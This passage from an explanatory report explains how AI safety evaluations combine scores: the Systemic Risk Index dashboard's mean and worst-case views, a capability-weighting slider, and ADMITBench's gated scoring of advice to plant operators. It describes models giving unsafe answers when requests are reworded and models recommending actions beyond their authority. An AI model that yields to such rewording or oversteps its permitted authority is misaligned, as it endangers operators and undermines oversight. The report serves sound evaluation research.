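- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers;
- loss of human control over a model.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to decide whether both each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. So even if a model stays below four separate thresholds, its developer must still judge the four risks together. The Code doesn't prescribe a formula for this. Developers must describe and justify their own criteria, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same four findings.

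### A dashboard with two kinds of average

The Systemic Risk Index is a public dashboard that organises evidence on the Code's four risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built it by giving 18 AI models 1,188 questions from 19 public safety tests, as described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model, the reverse of the registry's scale.

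Models may have seen the published questions in training, so the original wording doesn't count towards the score. The researchers instead change the wording or framing in four ways and place each request in a simulated work situation that puts pressure on the model. Users can choose how to combine the results. The mean view averages all the scores, while the worst-case view takes the lowest score on each question and averages those.

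Suppose each question has five versions, and a model scores 100 on a version if it responds safely and 0 if it doesn't. One model fails one version of every question. Another fails all five versions of 20% of the questions and none of the rest. Both have a mean of 80, but if each question is scored by its worst version, the first model averages 0 and the second 80. This matters if attackers can keep rewording a request, because every question has a version that gets an unsafe response from the first model.

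Across the 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points in the worst-case view, which uses the lowest of five scores instead of their average. Random variation alone would lower the result, so the drop isn't a precise measure of hidden danger.

Some rewritten questions also no longer test for the original harm. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled versions preserved it. If the other 17% were spread randomly, about 61% of questions would have at least one altered version among their five, and that version might have the lowest score.

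In the worst-case overview that Emmerson and colleagues print, each company's overall score equals the plain average of its four risk scores, not the worst of them, so a better score on one risk can offset a worse score on another. For instance, xAI and Z.ai have almost the same overall score, 59.6 and 59.3, but xAI scores 71.2 on cyberattacks and 41.4 on manipulation, while Z.ai scores 61.1 and 48.1. The dashboard shows the risk scores below the total, so anyone who reads all the rows can still see the difference.

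A slider lets users decide how much a model's general capability counts. If s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight given to capability, the result is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

For a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, the result is 80 if capability doesn't count, about 57 if both count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. Moving the slider can also change how the models rank. The slider is useful for exploring the evidence, but an approval body should fix the setting before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick the setting that gives the result it wants.

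Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood whether a high score was good or bad, but only ten said they understood what the score doesn't represent. The survey didn't test their understanding or whether the dashboard helped them make better decisions, and the researchers haven't compared the scores with any harm the models have caused in use.

### No total after a failed check

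*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates advice that AI models give to operators of industrial plants. It starts from the observation that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. For example, a model might recognise that a chemical reactor is losing cooling, but rely on a faulty flow meter or recommend a step that the operator isn't authorised to take.

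Each recommendation has to pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is reliable.
3. The recommendation reflects an understanding of the hazard.
4. Plant procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

The software scores a recommendation for usefulness only if it passes all five gates. If it fails any, the software returns "None" instead of a total, so an excellent diagnosis can't make up for a forbidden action. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate to a person" also count as valid recommendations, so a model can pass by being cautious when the evidence is poor.

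Misra and colleagues advise reporting the first failed gate separately from the full list of failures. This distinguishes two recommendations that fail for different reasons, even though neither receives a total score.

Averaging the usefulness scores can mislead because recommendations that fail the gates have no total. Suppose one model passes the gates on only 10 of 100 recommendations and averages 95 on those, while another passes on all 100 and averages 90. An average that skips the failures would rank the first model higher, so a fair comparison also has to show how many recommendations passed.

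The first version of ADMITBench covers only two plant set-ups, a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Its designers don't claim that it works for industry in general or that a passing model is ready for use. The gates also depend on how engineers describe each plant, so a dangerous recommendation could pass all five if the engineers leave out a hazard.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes similar gates for software that reads invoices and bank statements, with an allowance for small samples. The software would pass only if the upper limit for its rate of critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, were low enough. This proposal is also theoretical, and Lonkar reports no results from real documents.
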